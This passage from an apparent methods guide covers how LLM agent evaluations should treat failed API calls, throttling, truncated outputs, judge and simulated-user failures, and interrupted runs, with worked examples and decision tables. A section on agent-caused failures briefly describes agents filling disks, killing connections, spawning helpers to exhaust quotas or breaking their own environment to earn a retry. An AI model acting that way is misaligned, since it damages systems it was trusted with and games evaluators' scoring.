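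*ARE* takes a middle position, counting the time the model spends generating a response but not time lost to server failures. This is attractive in principle, but an outsider can't fully separate the model's generation time from delays on the server. A response that takes 18 seconds instead of 10 may come from a model that wrote more or from a busy server. Token counts can help here, because if the output is no longer than usual, the extra time probably came from the service.

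For a claim about what a model can do, there is a stronger case for treating variation in response times as noise, so the evaluator should set the limit high enough that it rarely ends a run. The simplest way to find that level is to run a pilot with a very generous limit. If the harness records when each run finished, the evaluator can recompute the score for any shorter limit and see where it starts to fall. This doesn't work if the agents know their limit, because they might have worked differently with less time. In *MorpheusAI*, for example, agents could check the remaining time at any point.

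For a claim about a deployed product, a clock limit close to what users would tolerate is appropriate, and waits should count toward it. The result then applies only to the service tier, region and dates tested. It can change if the provider later adds capacity, even if the model stays the same.

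## When a model call fails for good

Some calls still have no usable response after the harness runs out of retries. If the run continues, the harness has to replace the missing response with something, and that replacement can count toward the score as if the agent had chosen it.

### How a missing response becomes data

The substitute answer often comes from a few lines of error-handling code written to keep the program running. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks of about 600 players. In each round, a player chooses GREEN to cooperate or BROWN to defect. If ten tries at a call fail, the program enters GREEN. The study measures how often models cooperate, so each such failure would raise the measured cooperation rate. The published results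 are probably sound, because the main model never produced the formatting errors that could trigger this default. But on an overloaded API, the same code would make any model look more cooperative.

In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), agents revise an estimate over many turns while seeing their neighbours' estimates. If an agent's model call keeps failing, the harness repeats the agent's previous estimate, so the result looks the same as if the agent had considered the new information and kept its estimate.

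The harness in *Trace2Policy* (2026), which checks shipping documents, labels a case "default-pass" when the model call fails. In one experiment, a proxy setting caused every model call to return a 502 error. The researchers noticed only because 13.5% of cases had gone to the model and none had received a decision.

Other harnesses record a failed call as a skipped turn or a wrong answer. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), an agent that sends an invalid response gets one chance to correct it. If the correction also fails, the agent loses its turn to explore or has the unanswered cases marked incorrect. If the provider is at fault and five retries fail, the harness marks the whole run as failed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares models that grade other models' work, and counts a judgment as wrong if three attempts fail. That is reasonable for measuring a judge as a service, but it understates how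 well the model judges when it responds. The paper therefore also reports accuracy on valid responses alone.

Recording a failed call as no action can also make the agent look safer than it is, because in many safety tests the right behaviour is to do nothing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) guards against this by never treating an unscored run as a refusal or as a successful decision not to act.

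### The MANGO Arena pilot

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) gives an unusually full account of failed model calls that were counted in the results as agent behaviour. Four agents each run one company in a supply chain. The Retailer orders from the Distributor, the Distributor from the Factory, and the Factory from the Supplier, which decides how much to produce. Customers buy about 12 units per period from the Retailer. Goods normally arrive three periods after a company orders them. Each company starts with 24 units and $2,500, can't buy on credit, and can order at most 60 units at a time. The harness blocks any order that breaks these rules and logs a violation.

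Each agent makes one call per period. The input contains the rules, the company's current state, its last six periods and the messages on a public board. The agent returns a whole number of units to order, a message and a short explanation. A game has 12 periods and 48 decisions. Each model played six games, for a total of 288 decisions. Three games had normal supply, and in the other three a fire stopped the Supplier's production for three periods.

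The main measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. It shows how much small changes in demand grow as they move up the chain.

In the first round, Amar ran three models in parallel through OpenRouter, with up to five retries per call. For the second round, Amar tripled the output cap, lengthened the waits between retries, reduced the parallel load and reran the two models that had failures.

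| Model | Round | Output cap (tokens) | Failed calls out of 288 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 4,000 | 22 | Output cut off at the cap |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 12,000 | 7 | Whole cap spent on hidden reasoning |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1 | 4,000 | 0 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1 | 4,000 | 8 | Rate limit, after retries |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 12,000 | 1 | Malformed JSON |

The harness interpreted each failed call as "no valid order". The company ordered nothing that period, and the log gained a rule violation.

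A single false zero strongly affects the bullwhip ratio. Suppose a company orders 12 units every period, so its orders have a variance of 0. If one failed call turns a 12 into a 0, the variance rises to 11. Customer demand spread evenly from 9 to 15 units has a variance of 4, so the ratio goes from 0 to 2.75. The error also spreads through the supply chain, because the supplier sees a sudden drop in demand and the company may run short three periods later and order extra.

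The effect on rule violations is even clearer. With failed calls included, DeepSeek had at least 22 violations in the first round, Luna at least 8 and GLM 7, so GLM looked best because all its calls succeeded. With those calls excluded, GLM still has 7, the most of the three, while DeepSeek and Luna have one each in the second round.

Luna's failures were easy to fix. The account was limited to 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the harness kept to that limit. At that rate, all 288 calls take less than 15 minutes, so keeping to the limit from the start would have caused little delay.

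DeepSeek's failures were harder to eliminate. The higher cap reduced them from 22 to 7, but each of the remaining seven used exactly 12,000 output tokens and returned no visible text. Their inputs were only about 1,000 tokens long, and two of the seven involved the fire. Amar concludes that raising the cap further is unlikely to help.

MANGO Arena now records failed calls separately from violations. Amar recommends that evaluations distinguish agents that made a decision from agents that never did, and report the number of the latter separately. The orders alone aren't enough to work out that number here, because agents often choose to order nothing. DeepSeek and Luna did so in 39% to 60% of their second-round decisions, depending on the model and condition, so a few zeros caused by failed calls would be impossible to identify afterwards.

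### Throttling, output caps and refusals

Luna and DeepSeek both failed to return decisions, but for different reasons. Luna's eight failures came from throttling, which depends on the account and how fast the harness sends requests, so they aren't evidence about its ability to manage a supply chain. DeepSeek failed seven times despite having 12,000 tokens for an answer that needed perhaps a hundred, and a company that used it would face the same failures. Evaluators can reasonably count these seven against the model, as long as they report them as missing answers and not as orders of zero.

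This also happens with models other than DeepSeek. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial exams, found that answers cut off at the output limit came mainly from five open-weight models that sometimes fail to control the length of their reasoning.

How an evaluator treats calls that fail for good can reverse a result. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) tested ways of prompting models, with 200 evaluations for each combination of model and method. The last two columns below are calculated from its failure counts for Gemma 4 on problems from the chess site Lichess.

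| Method | Output-limit failures | Other zero scores | Share above zero, all evaluations | Share above zero, without output-limit failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 49 | 84 | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| Chain of thought | 97 | 41 | 31.0% | 60.2% |
| Debate | 12 | 114 | 37.0% | 39.4% |

Chain of thought, which asks the model to reason step by step, ranks last at 31.0% if output-limit failures count as wrong and first at 60.2% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 60.2% is probably too high, because the model is more likely to run out of tokens on hard problems, so leaving out those failures makes the remaining set easier. The 31.0% is the better estimate of what a user would get at that output limit.

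The token count helps identify why a response was truncated. If the output stops exactly at the requested cap, the evaluator can raise the cap once and see which failures remain. If it stops well below the cap, the host may be enforcing a lower limit, which is a service failure. *AdaExploreBench* allows one new attempt after a truncated response. This gives a second chance to models that tend to overrun, so evaluators should apply the same rule to every model and report it with the results.

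Refusals usually count as the model's behaviour too. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which compares successive versions of GPT-5, excludes API errors from the accuracy calculation and reports their rate separately, but counts refusals, formatting failures and truncated answers as failures of the model.

A status code alone isn't enough to sort failures this way. Li and colleagues measured hosted open-weight models and found responses that had a successful status code but an error message in the body, and streams that contained error descriptions in no fixed field. A harness that doesn't check for these could add the provider's error message to the history as if the agent had written it.

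### How small failure rates add up

If 1% of calls fail for good and failures are independent, then by the formula given earlier, 33% of 40-call runs and 87% of 200-call runs contain at least one failed call. For 95% of 200-call runs to have no such failures, at most about one call in 3,900 can fail for good.

Failures usually cluster, so they affect fewer runs but do more harm to each. If 100 runs of 40 calls each have 40 failures in total and the failures are independent, about 33 runs are affected, mostly once each. If the failures instead come from an outage that hits ten runs for four calls in a row, 90 runs are unaffected, but the other ten each lose four consecutive steps. An agent might recover from one missing step but not from four. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, the harness substituted at most 3.18% of estimates on average in any included condition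 of one task, but 37.87% in one trial.

Clustering can also bias a comparison. All eight of Luna's throttled calls fell in the three games without a fire, where they made up 5.6% of calls. The false zeros therefore inflated order variance only in the baseline, which would make the fire look less disruptive than it was. (Amar's later reruns show that the ratios also vary widely without any failed calls, so the failures explain only part of the odd first-round result.)

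Failures sometimes cluster according to the order of the tasks. In *TraceCoder* (2026), a series of 20 experiments used up a free quota after about three to five experiments, and the two that failed both did so while the quota was exhausted. If every model works through the tasks in the same order, the later tasks will tend to have more failures and look harder. Randomising the order prevents this, though it doesn't recover the missing responses.

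An evaluator can partly check whether the tasks lost to failed calls are unusual. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) tests how planted documents mislead models that answer from search results. API errors removed 271 questions, or 9.1%, from one combination of model, search method and attack. The researchers compared success rates without the attack and found them nearly equal, at 38.4% for the lost questions and 39.5% for the rest (p = 0.78). A difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely, although this check doesn't measure how the model would have answered the lost questions under attack. The researchers also excluded those questions from the other conditions in that comparison, so that each had the same set.

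### When the judge fails

Calls to the judge, the model that grades the runs, can fail too. ClawEnvKit, as mentioned, assigns a score of 0.5 when that happens. If a share q of judge calls fail at random and the judge's average would otherwise be s, the recorded average is:

(1 − q) × s + q × 0.5

| Judge calls that fail | Strong agent | Weak agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
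| 10% | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The gap between the agents shrinks by the share of calls that fail. The effect on the final score is smaller, because Li and colleagues cap the judge's weight at 55% of the completion score for most tasks, and completion makes up 80% of the total. At that maximum weight, a 10% failure rate lowers the strong agent's final score by 1.8 points and raises the weak one's by 1.3.

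A failed judge call can turn a failing run into a pass. Suppose an agent earns 40% on the rule-based checks, recovers from every injected error, breaks no safety rule and deserves zero from the judge. It should score 0.34. If the judge call fails, the judge's grade is recorded as 0.5 and the score rises to 0.56, above ClawEnvKit's default pass threshold of 0.5. The error wouldn't be visible in the log of scores, because the judge also gives 0.5 for partial success.

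When a judge call fails, it would be better to leave the grade blank and call the judge again later. The transcript doesn't change, so a failed judge call rarely has to affect the results, unlike a failed agent call. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026), a criterion that a grader failed to answer is inconclusive and never counts as a pass.

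Retrying doesn't help when a judge model fails because of the content it is grading. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which evaluates Portuguese-language models, the judge, Claude, refused to grade two of the six safety questions whatever the answer, so the average silently left them out. The researchers now print the number of graded items beside each average.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reran missing grades on locally hosted judges at temperature zero and got the same unusable outputs. One judge was missing only 54 of 8,400 scores, but 25 of those were for instruction following, and 19 of the 25 were for answers from one model. A low overall failure rate can hide a problem that mostly affects one of the models being compared. To handle refusals, *JudgeSense* (2026) repeats its comparisons on only the items that every judge graded, and also runs a stricter version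 that counts each refusal as a disagreement.

### When the simulated user fails

Some evaluations also use a model to play the agent's customer or employer. If a call to that model fails, the agent may get an empty message, an error message or no reply. An agent that has asked for permission to spend money must then either wait and fail the task, or act without approval. Neither outcome fairly measures the agent's judgment, because it never received an answer to its request.

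Switching the simulated user to another model during an outage isn't safe either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the model that played the user, and the agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

A successful call can also return a bad reply. Annotators who reviewed conversations from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, found that the simulated user's errors prevented success in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. Olieslagers and colleagues read all 1,910 exchanges with their simulated user and judged 11% of its decisions wrong. They excluded 32 runs, each only from the measures on which an error could have changed the grade. For example, an email the agent sent without permission still counted as a violation if the wrong reply came later.

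### Pausing, stopping, resuming or continuing

When an agent's call has failed for good, the harness has four options.

| Option | Defensible when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | The cause is temporary and the environment can wait | Clock time, and a machine that stays occupied |
| Resume from a checkpoint | The harness can restore both the environment and the history | Storage and extra code |
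| Stop the run | Later steps depend on the missing one and the harness can't restore the state | The work so far, and a run without a score |
| Continue with a marked gap | The missing decision is one of many and stopping would destroy much more data | Effects on later steps |

Pausing is usually best for throttling and outages. MANGO Arena's game doesn't advance until all four agents have decided, so a pause of several minutes would not have affected it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* retried temporary API errors until they succeeded and collected a complete set of responses. A pause is unsuitable if a real-time process, such as a server or a training job, keeps running during it. Pausing also doesn't help with a refusal or an exhausted output cap, because the provider is already working normally.

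A checkpoint lets the harness free the machine and continue later. Checkpointing is easy in MANGO Arena, where each call contains all the information the agent has and the game's state fits in a small table. A coding agent's checkpoint must include its files, databases and running processes. Inspect's retry command works at the coarser level of whole runs. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, it keeps the completed runs of an interrupted evaluation and repeats only the others.

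Stopping the run is the honest choice when the harness can't restore the state. Inspect doesn't score a run that ended in an error, and it displays a warning. The evaluator can also set the number or percentage of errors to tolerate before the whole evaluation fails.

Continuing after a failed call makes most sense in large simulations. With 625 players in a network, abandoning a round because of one failed call would discard 624 good decisions. But a failure can still affect other agents even if it is marked in the data. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, the main summaries omit the substituted estimates, but neighbouring agents had already seen them. The researchers repeated the analysis with them included and none of the main classifications changed, but they point out that this can't show what the missing responses would have been.

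*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports the same problem in a negotiation game. Sustained throttling of one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, exhausted the retries 20 times, and each time the harness entered a request for zero resources. The researchers excluded those rounds. In games where the same partners meet again, the other agent would have seen the zero and might have adjusted its later offers, so also excluding every later round of those games would be safer.

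If the missing decisions don't affect anything else, the evaluator can calculate how much they could change the result. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) tested whether models would edit a pay stub, with three wordings of the request and 150 planned trials for each. Rate limits produced 28 errors, and five trials never got a result. The three wordings had 21, 49 and 98 cases of compliance if all five missing trials are counted as non-compliance, and 22, 51 and 100 if all five are counted as compliance, so their ranking is the same either way.

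## Deciding which interrupted runs to score, rerun or leave out

A run can continue after a failed call, with a gap where the call's result should be. If a service failure ends the run, there is no final result, and the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Published evaluations score such a run as zero, drop it from the average, or replace it with a new run of the same task. This choice can change a score by several points.

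### One set of runs, several scores

Suppose an evaluation has 100 short tasks and 100 long tasks, with one run of each. The agent can solve 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, so its true score is 60%. Service failures interrupt 2% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones. Within each group, the interruptions have nothing to do with whether the run would have succeeded. On average, the evaluator then has these results:

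| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Interrupted runs | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Finished runs | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| Solved | 78.4 | 28 | 106.4 |

The score depends on what happens to the 32 interrupted runs.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | 106.4 / 200 | 53.2% |
| Drop them | 106.4 / 168 | 63.3% |
| Replace them until every task has a finished run | (80 + 40) / 200 | 60% |
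| Drop them, but weight the groups as planned | (78.4 / 98 + 28 / 70) / 2 | 60% |

Scoring the interrupted runs as zero counts the provider's failures against the agent and lowers its score by 6.8 points. Dropping them raises the score by 3.3 points, because most of the missing runs are on the harder tasks. Short tasks make up half of the plan but 58% of the finished runs. A second model of equal ability with no interruptions would score 60%. It would look clearly better than the first model if the first model's interrupted runs were scored as zero, and slightly worse if they were dropped.

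Replacing the interrupted runs gives the right answer here but takes the most runs. If the provider keeps interrupting 30% of long runs, 9 of the first 30 replacements will be interrupted too, and the evaluator will need about 43 replacement runs in total to fill every gap.

Weighting by group needs no extra runs. The evaluator calculates the success rate among finished runs in each group, then averages the groups according to their share of the planned tasks:

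score = Σ (planned share of group × solved in group / finished in group)

The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at any scores, using something known for every task, such as the time limit or the number of calls in a pilot run. If each task has several runs, each task can be its own group, and the evaluator then averages within tasks first. The method fails for any group in which no run finished.

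It also relies on the assumption that, within a group, interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as finished ones. Without any assumption, the evaluator can only give bounds. The score would be 53.2% if all 32 interrupted runs had failed and (106.4 + 32) / 200 = 69.2% if all had succeeded. The bounds always differ by the share of planned runs that are missing, here 16 points. Scoring interrupted runs as zero gives the lower bound, so the result is misleading unless it is reported as a worst case. One round of replacements would narrow the bounds to about 58% and 63%.

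### Why long runs go missing more often

The interruption rates in the example are realistic. If one call in a thousand fails permanently, about 2% of runs with 20 calls and 30% of runs with 360 calls will be interrupted. Throttling also most affects the large calls late in long runs, and an outage is more likely to interrupt a run that lasts for hours.

The same causes can operate within a group. A stuck agent often keeps making calls, so runs that will fail may last longer than runs that will succeed. Suppose service failures interrupt 15% of the long runs that would have succeeded and 40% of those that would have failed. The overall interruption rate is still 30%, but the finished runs now contain 34 successes and 36 failures, a success rate of 48.6% instead of 40%. Weighting by group then gives 64.3% for the whole evaluation.

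Rerunning interrupted tasks doesn't fully solve this problem either. If every long run has a 40% chance of success and the provider stays as unreliable as before, repeating each task until a run finishes also gives 48.6%. Even if no replacement run is interrupted, the result is 46%, because 24 of the 30 interrupted runs would have failed and each gets a new chance. Resuming the interrupted runs avoids the bias because it keeps the work already done, good or bad. An evaluator who can't resume runs can check whether failed runs made more calls than successful ones on the same kind of task. If they did, the adjusted score is probably too high.

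Interruptions can also affect the compared methods differently. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares ways for groups of AI agents to coordinate, and notes that rate limits reduced the completion rate for some models, "introducing potential selection bias". With 16 agents, the best method makes 16 calls one after another, while another makes one call to a coordinating agent and then 16 in parallel. Parallel calls are more likely to exceed a rate limit, so the two methods could have lost different tasks. Completion rates for each method and model would let readers calculate how much this could affect the comparison.

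### Rules that replace lost runs

Accelerate Bench, the test of how well agents speed up scientific programs, has an unusually complete account of its lost runs. In version 1.0, eight agents had three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, which makes 768. Liu and colleagues list what happened to the other runs as well:

| Category | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| API failure after all retries | 215 |
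| Cancelled by the infrastructure | 108 |
| Infrastructure error while running | 18 |
| Ended with an error of unknown cause | 4 |
| Verifier fault or missing verifier result | 4 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Replaced by its own continuation | 13 |

The rows add up to 1,195 runs. More than a third of them didn't count, half of those because of API failures. Scoring those 215 runs as zero would have made the ranking of agents depend partly on the reliability of several providers, so Liu and colleagues reran or resumed each one instead. They still scored failures that the agent caused, such as wrong output or running out of memory or time.

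Liu and colleagues chose the three scored runs by completion time and status, without regard to the scores. This is a good rule, but when an evaluator keeps the most recent runs, each extra run pushes out an older one, so someone who disliked a result could remove it by running the task again. Liu and colleagues say that they scheduled replacements according to which runs were missing and whether the API was available. Under the stricter rule in version 1.1, they fix the replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is. They also plan to release every run, including failed and replaced ones.

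Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) follow a similar policy in *Async-RBench*, which tests how agents handle results that arrive while they are working. They repeat a run only when a documented infrastructure fault prevents them from scoring it, and they keep the same task, model, settings and repetition number. Each planned run contributes exactly one valid score. They never count scores that are still missing as zeros, and they report any incomplete average with the number of tasks and runs behind it.

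This matters because the differences in their main comparison are small. Each agent has 600 runs with results delivered one at a time and 600 with results delivered together, and the success rates differ by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. One percentage point is six runs, so scoring six lost runs as zero in one condition could create or erase the smallest of these differences. For paired analyses, Zeng and colleagues use only pairs in which both runs have a valid score, which keeps the mix of tasks the same.

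Faults are documented only if someone notices them. When people checked the automatic grading of 405 randomly chosen runs, they agreed with 96.6% of the decisions, and all the disagreements came from infrastructure failures. Zeng and colleagues fixed the causes and reran every affected run. Without that check, the affected runs would have stayed in the data with ordinary scores.

### Rules that drop runs or score them as zero

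*APEX-Accounting* (2026) drops runs that end because of a provider's API error or a system failure. It scores runs that fail because of the model as zero, including empty answers and runs that use up their budget without submitting anything. Dropping runs is fairly safe here because the benchmark plans eight per task, so losing one usually leaves several others. After these exclusions, comparisons between two models cover 156 to 160 tasks, so the mix of tasks can change only slightly. The exclusions could still bias results within tasks.

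*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that repair computer infrastructure, is much stricter. It leaves an interrupted run unscored and reruns the task only if the fault occurs before the agent starts. If the agent times out or exits abnormally, the verifier still grades the state of the system. A run scores zero if the system is too damaged for the verifier to work, as does a planned run with no result.

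The rule exists because these agents have full control of the machines and can cut off a network or disable a server. Gao and colleagues want to ensure that "an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". The rule is easy to apply and hard to exploit, but it also counts an API outage in the tenth minute against the agent. Each configuration has only 36 runs, so losing one that would have been perfect lowers its score by up to 2.8 points. Two such losses could exceed the 4.9-point gap between the top two configurations. For tasks of this kind, it would be fairer to keep the strict rule for damage inside the environment and allow a replacement run when the harness has logged a provider error on the model call itself.

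Dividing by a fixed number of tasks can have the same effect as scoring interrupted runs as zero. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the number of solved tasks by all 191 planned tasks and report missing records separately. A missing record therefore lowers accuracy as much as a failure does. The rule has no effect when the data are complete, but when records are missing, the result is a lower bound on the accuracy that complete data would give.

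Some studies keep only runs with a recognised ending. In their analysis of failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues kept runs that passed, gave a wrong answer or reached the agent's time limit. They removed the rest, roughly 27% of the original runs, for reasons such as provider interruptions, login errors and crashed sandboxes.

This is a reasonable way to study how agents fail, but the removed share is large. If the remaining 73% of runs gave a score of 60%, the score over all runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. The finding that more than half of failed runs timed out also describes only the retained runs. If half of the retained runs had passed and half of the failures were timeouts, counting the removed runs as non-timeout failures would reduce the share of timeouts from 50% to 29%. The overall figure of 27% also doesn't show whether every agent lost the same share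 of runs.

A filter can remove the agent's own failures along with the provider's. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who test how agents manage several jobs at once in AOS-Bench, keep the first three runs that pass a list of checks. A run fails if it was throttled, reached an output cap or had fewer than eight steps. For a workload of 10 or 20 jobs, fewer than eight steps almost certainly means something broke. But the filter also applies to single-job runs, where an agent might finish or give up that quickly. Excluding output-cap failures also favors models that can't control the length of their reasoning.

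Zhu and colleagues handle faulty graders more carefully. They found ten tasks with at least one "false zero", a score of 0 from a grader that never ran, which they recognised because the output contained no test results. To keep the comparison fair, they removed these tasks and one other from every system's results in both conditions, leaving 87 of 100 task slots in the medium workloads and 79 of 100 in the heavy ones.

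### Choosing reruns after seeing the scores

If an evaluator reruns each failure once and keeps the better result, an agent with a 40% chance of success on each run will score 64% on average, since 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Evaluators can introduce the same bias without intending to when they troubleshoot failed runs.

Rerunning interrupted runs only if they failed inflates the score, even when the interruptions did no harm. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 long tasks, and the logs show a brief provider error in 20 runs. The errors had no effect on the results, so those runs succeeded at the same 40% rate, with 8 successes and 12 failures. The evaluator checks only the failed runs for errors and reruns the 12 that had them. About five now succeed, and the score rises to about 45%. If the evaluator had checked all the logs and rerun all 20, the expected score would have stayed at 40%.

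Whether to rerun should therefore depend on the logged fault and never on the score, and the harness should search successful runs for the same faults. In their study of consumer agents, Olieslagers and colleagues also apply this rule to the served model. They rerun any run that a different host served in part, and replace the old run only if the intended host served all of the new one. They record each replacement beside the original, and they settled every case by the second try. A limit on replacements is also sensible, because unlimited reruns give an evaluator many chances to stop at a good result.

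Regrading a run is safer than rerunning it because the agent's work doesn't change. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, found that 14 of 47 submissions had scored zero because a packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980. The researchers changed the dates and regraded the submissions. For another 61 runs, the harness had failed to seal a copy of the agent's files, so they graded the files left on the machine. Two runs had both versions, and their scores matched, which is a useful check despite the small sample. Runs that never submitted an answer still scored zero.

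Evaluators should apply the corrected grader to all runs, including those that passed. Regrading only the failed runs fixes the errors that lowered scores but leaves the ones that raised them.

### Extra time through continuation

A continuation resumes an interrupted run with its history and files. It wastes less work than a replacement and avoids the bias towards runs that finish quickly, but it can give the agent more time than others had.

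In Accelerate Bench 1.0, a continuation started with a new eight-hour limit instead of the time the original run had left, so an agent interrupted after seven hours could work for 15 in total. The effect was probably small. An earlier set of 842 runs included 91 continuations. The median combined time of a continuation and the run it continued was 2.92 hours, and only 10 of the 91 had a combined time over eight hours.

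Some agents got more of the extra time than others, though. Kimi K3 had one scored run per task, and 16 of its 32 runs were continuations, compared with one for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 still finished eleventh of twelve agents, but its score isn't fully comparable with GLM-5.3's because more of its runs had extra time. If the harness saves the elapsed time with each checkpoint, it can give a continuation only the time left from the original limit. The same method works for limits on tokens, turns and cost.

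The interruption also shouldn't give the agent any new information. If the harness adds a message that the session was restored, the agent may review its work and catch a mistake it would otherwise have missed. The cleanest way to continue is to resend the failed call unchanged.

### When the agent causes the failure

An agent can end its own run in ways that look like a service failure. It may fill the disk, kill the process that connects it to the model, or start so many helpers that the account reaches its rate limit. If evaluators replace such runs with new ones, reckless agents get more chances than careful ones.

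Accelerate Bench scores a run that exhausts its memory as the agent's failure, even though the operating system reports it as a killed process. That seems right when the memory limit is part of the task. Similarly, if an agent finishes before a result it was supposed to handle has arrived, Zeng and colleagues score its response to that result as zero.

Throttling caused by the agent itself is harder to judge. If one agent starts three helpers and another starts thirty, the second will get more 429 errors on the same quota. Whether to count this as a failure depends on what the evaluation allows and what it is meant to test. If the instructions or the harness limit parallel calls and the agent stays within that limit, the evaluator has provided too little quota and should rerun the task. If the evaluation is meant to test how an agent manages limited resources, the throttling should count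 in the score.

The log has to record the order of events. A provider error followed by a crash suggests a service failure, while a connection error that follows a command changing the network settings suggests that the agent caused the problem. If the order is unclear, the evaluator can compute the score under each explanation.

### Timeouts after heavy throttling

A run that reaches its time limit after long retry waits fits neither category well. The agent didn't finish, but the waits used up part of its time.

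Suppose an agent normally solves 40 of 100 long tasks. On a busy evening, throttling delays every run, and the agent solves 30 tasks, gives a wrong answer on 20 and times out on 50. The table shows the expected number of solved tasks under four policies, assuming that throttling only slows the runs and that the provider later returns to normal.

| Policy | Solved |
|---|---|
| Count the timeouts as failures | 30 |
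| Rerun only the 50 timeouts | 50 |
| Rerun all 100 runs | 40 |
| Resume the 50 timeouts and give back the lost time | 40 |

Rerunning only the runs that timed out overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points. Most of those 50 runs would have failed even without throttling, but rerunning gives each a new 40% chance of success, while the runs that already succeeded stay in the data.

A better rule selects runs by their exposure to the fault. For example, the evaluator can decide in advance to rerun every run that lost more than 10% of its time limit to waits, whether it passed, failed or timed out. The threshold is arbitrary, so the evaluator needs to publish it with the method. Quick successes will still tend to fall below the threshold because they have less time to accumulate waits. Rerunning everything that started during the bad period avoids that problem but requires more reruns.

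A limit on working time, which excludes most waits, prevents many of these cases. If the runs are already complete and the budget is spent, the evaluator can report one score that counts the affected timeouts as failures and another that treats them as missing. If both scores lead to the same conclusion, how the timeouts are classified doesn't matter much. Olieslagers and colleagues did a similar check on runs they had excluded because of errors by the simulated user. Putting those runs back changed no configuration's rates by more than 0.8 points.

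### A decision table and a run account

The table below combines the most defensible parts of these rules. An evaluator should adopt it, or a variant, before the first scored run.

| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Setup failed before the agent's first call | Start again without a score |
| The provider failed and a checkpoint exists | Resume with the remaining time and budget |
| The provider failed and there is no checkpoint | Replace with one new run, and use its result whatever it is |
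| The replacement also failed, or the model is no longer available | Leave the run missing, weight by group and print the bounds |
| The wrong model or host served part of the run | Replace it, whether it passed or failed |
| The grader failed but the agent's output survives | Grade again, with the same grader for all runs |
| The agent gave a wrong answer, submitted nothing or exhausted a limit | Score it |
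| The agent damaged its own environment | Score what remains, or zero if grading is impossible |
| The run timed out with few waits | Score it |
| Waits exceeded the published threshold | Rerun every such run, including successes |
| The provider's safety system stopped the run | Follow the refusal policy chosen before the evaluation |
| The cause is unknown | Report the score with the run as a failure and as missing |

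A report should also account for every run started, separately for each model, because a total can hide much heavier losses for one model. The example below uses the 200 tasks from the start of this section after one round of replacements, with counts rounded to whole runs. A real account would also divide the lost runs by cause and add rows for continued, regraded and timed-out runs.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All |
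|---|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Runs started, including replacements | 102 | 130 | 232 |
| Original runs that finished | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| Original runs lost to service failures | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Replacements that finished | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Replacements lost to service failures | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Scored runs | 100 | 91 | 191 |
| Planned runs without a score | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Solved | 80 | 36 | 116 |
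| Score, with groups weighted as planned | 80.0% | 39.6% | 59.8% |
| Bounds with no assumption about missing runs | 80.0% | 36.0% to 45.0% | 58.0% to 62.5% |

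## What to record about runs, calls and throttling

An evaluator can apply rules for scoring, replacing or dropping runs only if the log shows what went wrong in each run and when. Many logs lack this information because they contain only the final response to each call, without the failed attempts before it. A complete record covers three levels: the evaluation, the call and each attempt (HTTP request) within the call.

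### The evaluation record

The harness can write most of this record once, at the start.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Task version, code commit, and whether the files had uncommitted changes | Identifies the tasks, instructions and grader; a commit alone misleads if someone had edited the files since |
| Versions of the harness and its packages | Libraries set defaults, translate parameters and may retry |
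| Requested model, API version and endpoint | Shows whether the name was a snapshot and which defaults applied |
| Provider, host and region | Lets others compare the evaluation with a known fault on one platform |
| Service tier and known quotas | Lets others calculate how much throttling to expect |
| Concurrency settings and every later change | Shows how much load the harness produced |
| Retry policy in each layer, timeouts and run limits | Determines which delays become failures |
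| Start and end times, in UTC | Lets others check the provider's incident history |
| Purpose: debugging, pilot or final | Keeps trial runs out of the results |

Package versions can change how a model is tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers' models a common interface, initially did not support reasoning for GPT-5. The same evaluation code could therefore have tested GPT-5 differently before and after a library update.

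### The call and attempt records

The call record describes what the model received and returned.

| Field for each call | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run, step and role (agent, judge or simulated user) | Shows where a failure occurred and what it could affect |
| Served model | Reveals fallbacks and routing errors |
| Request identifier | Lets the provider's support staff find the request |
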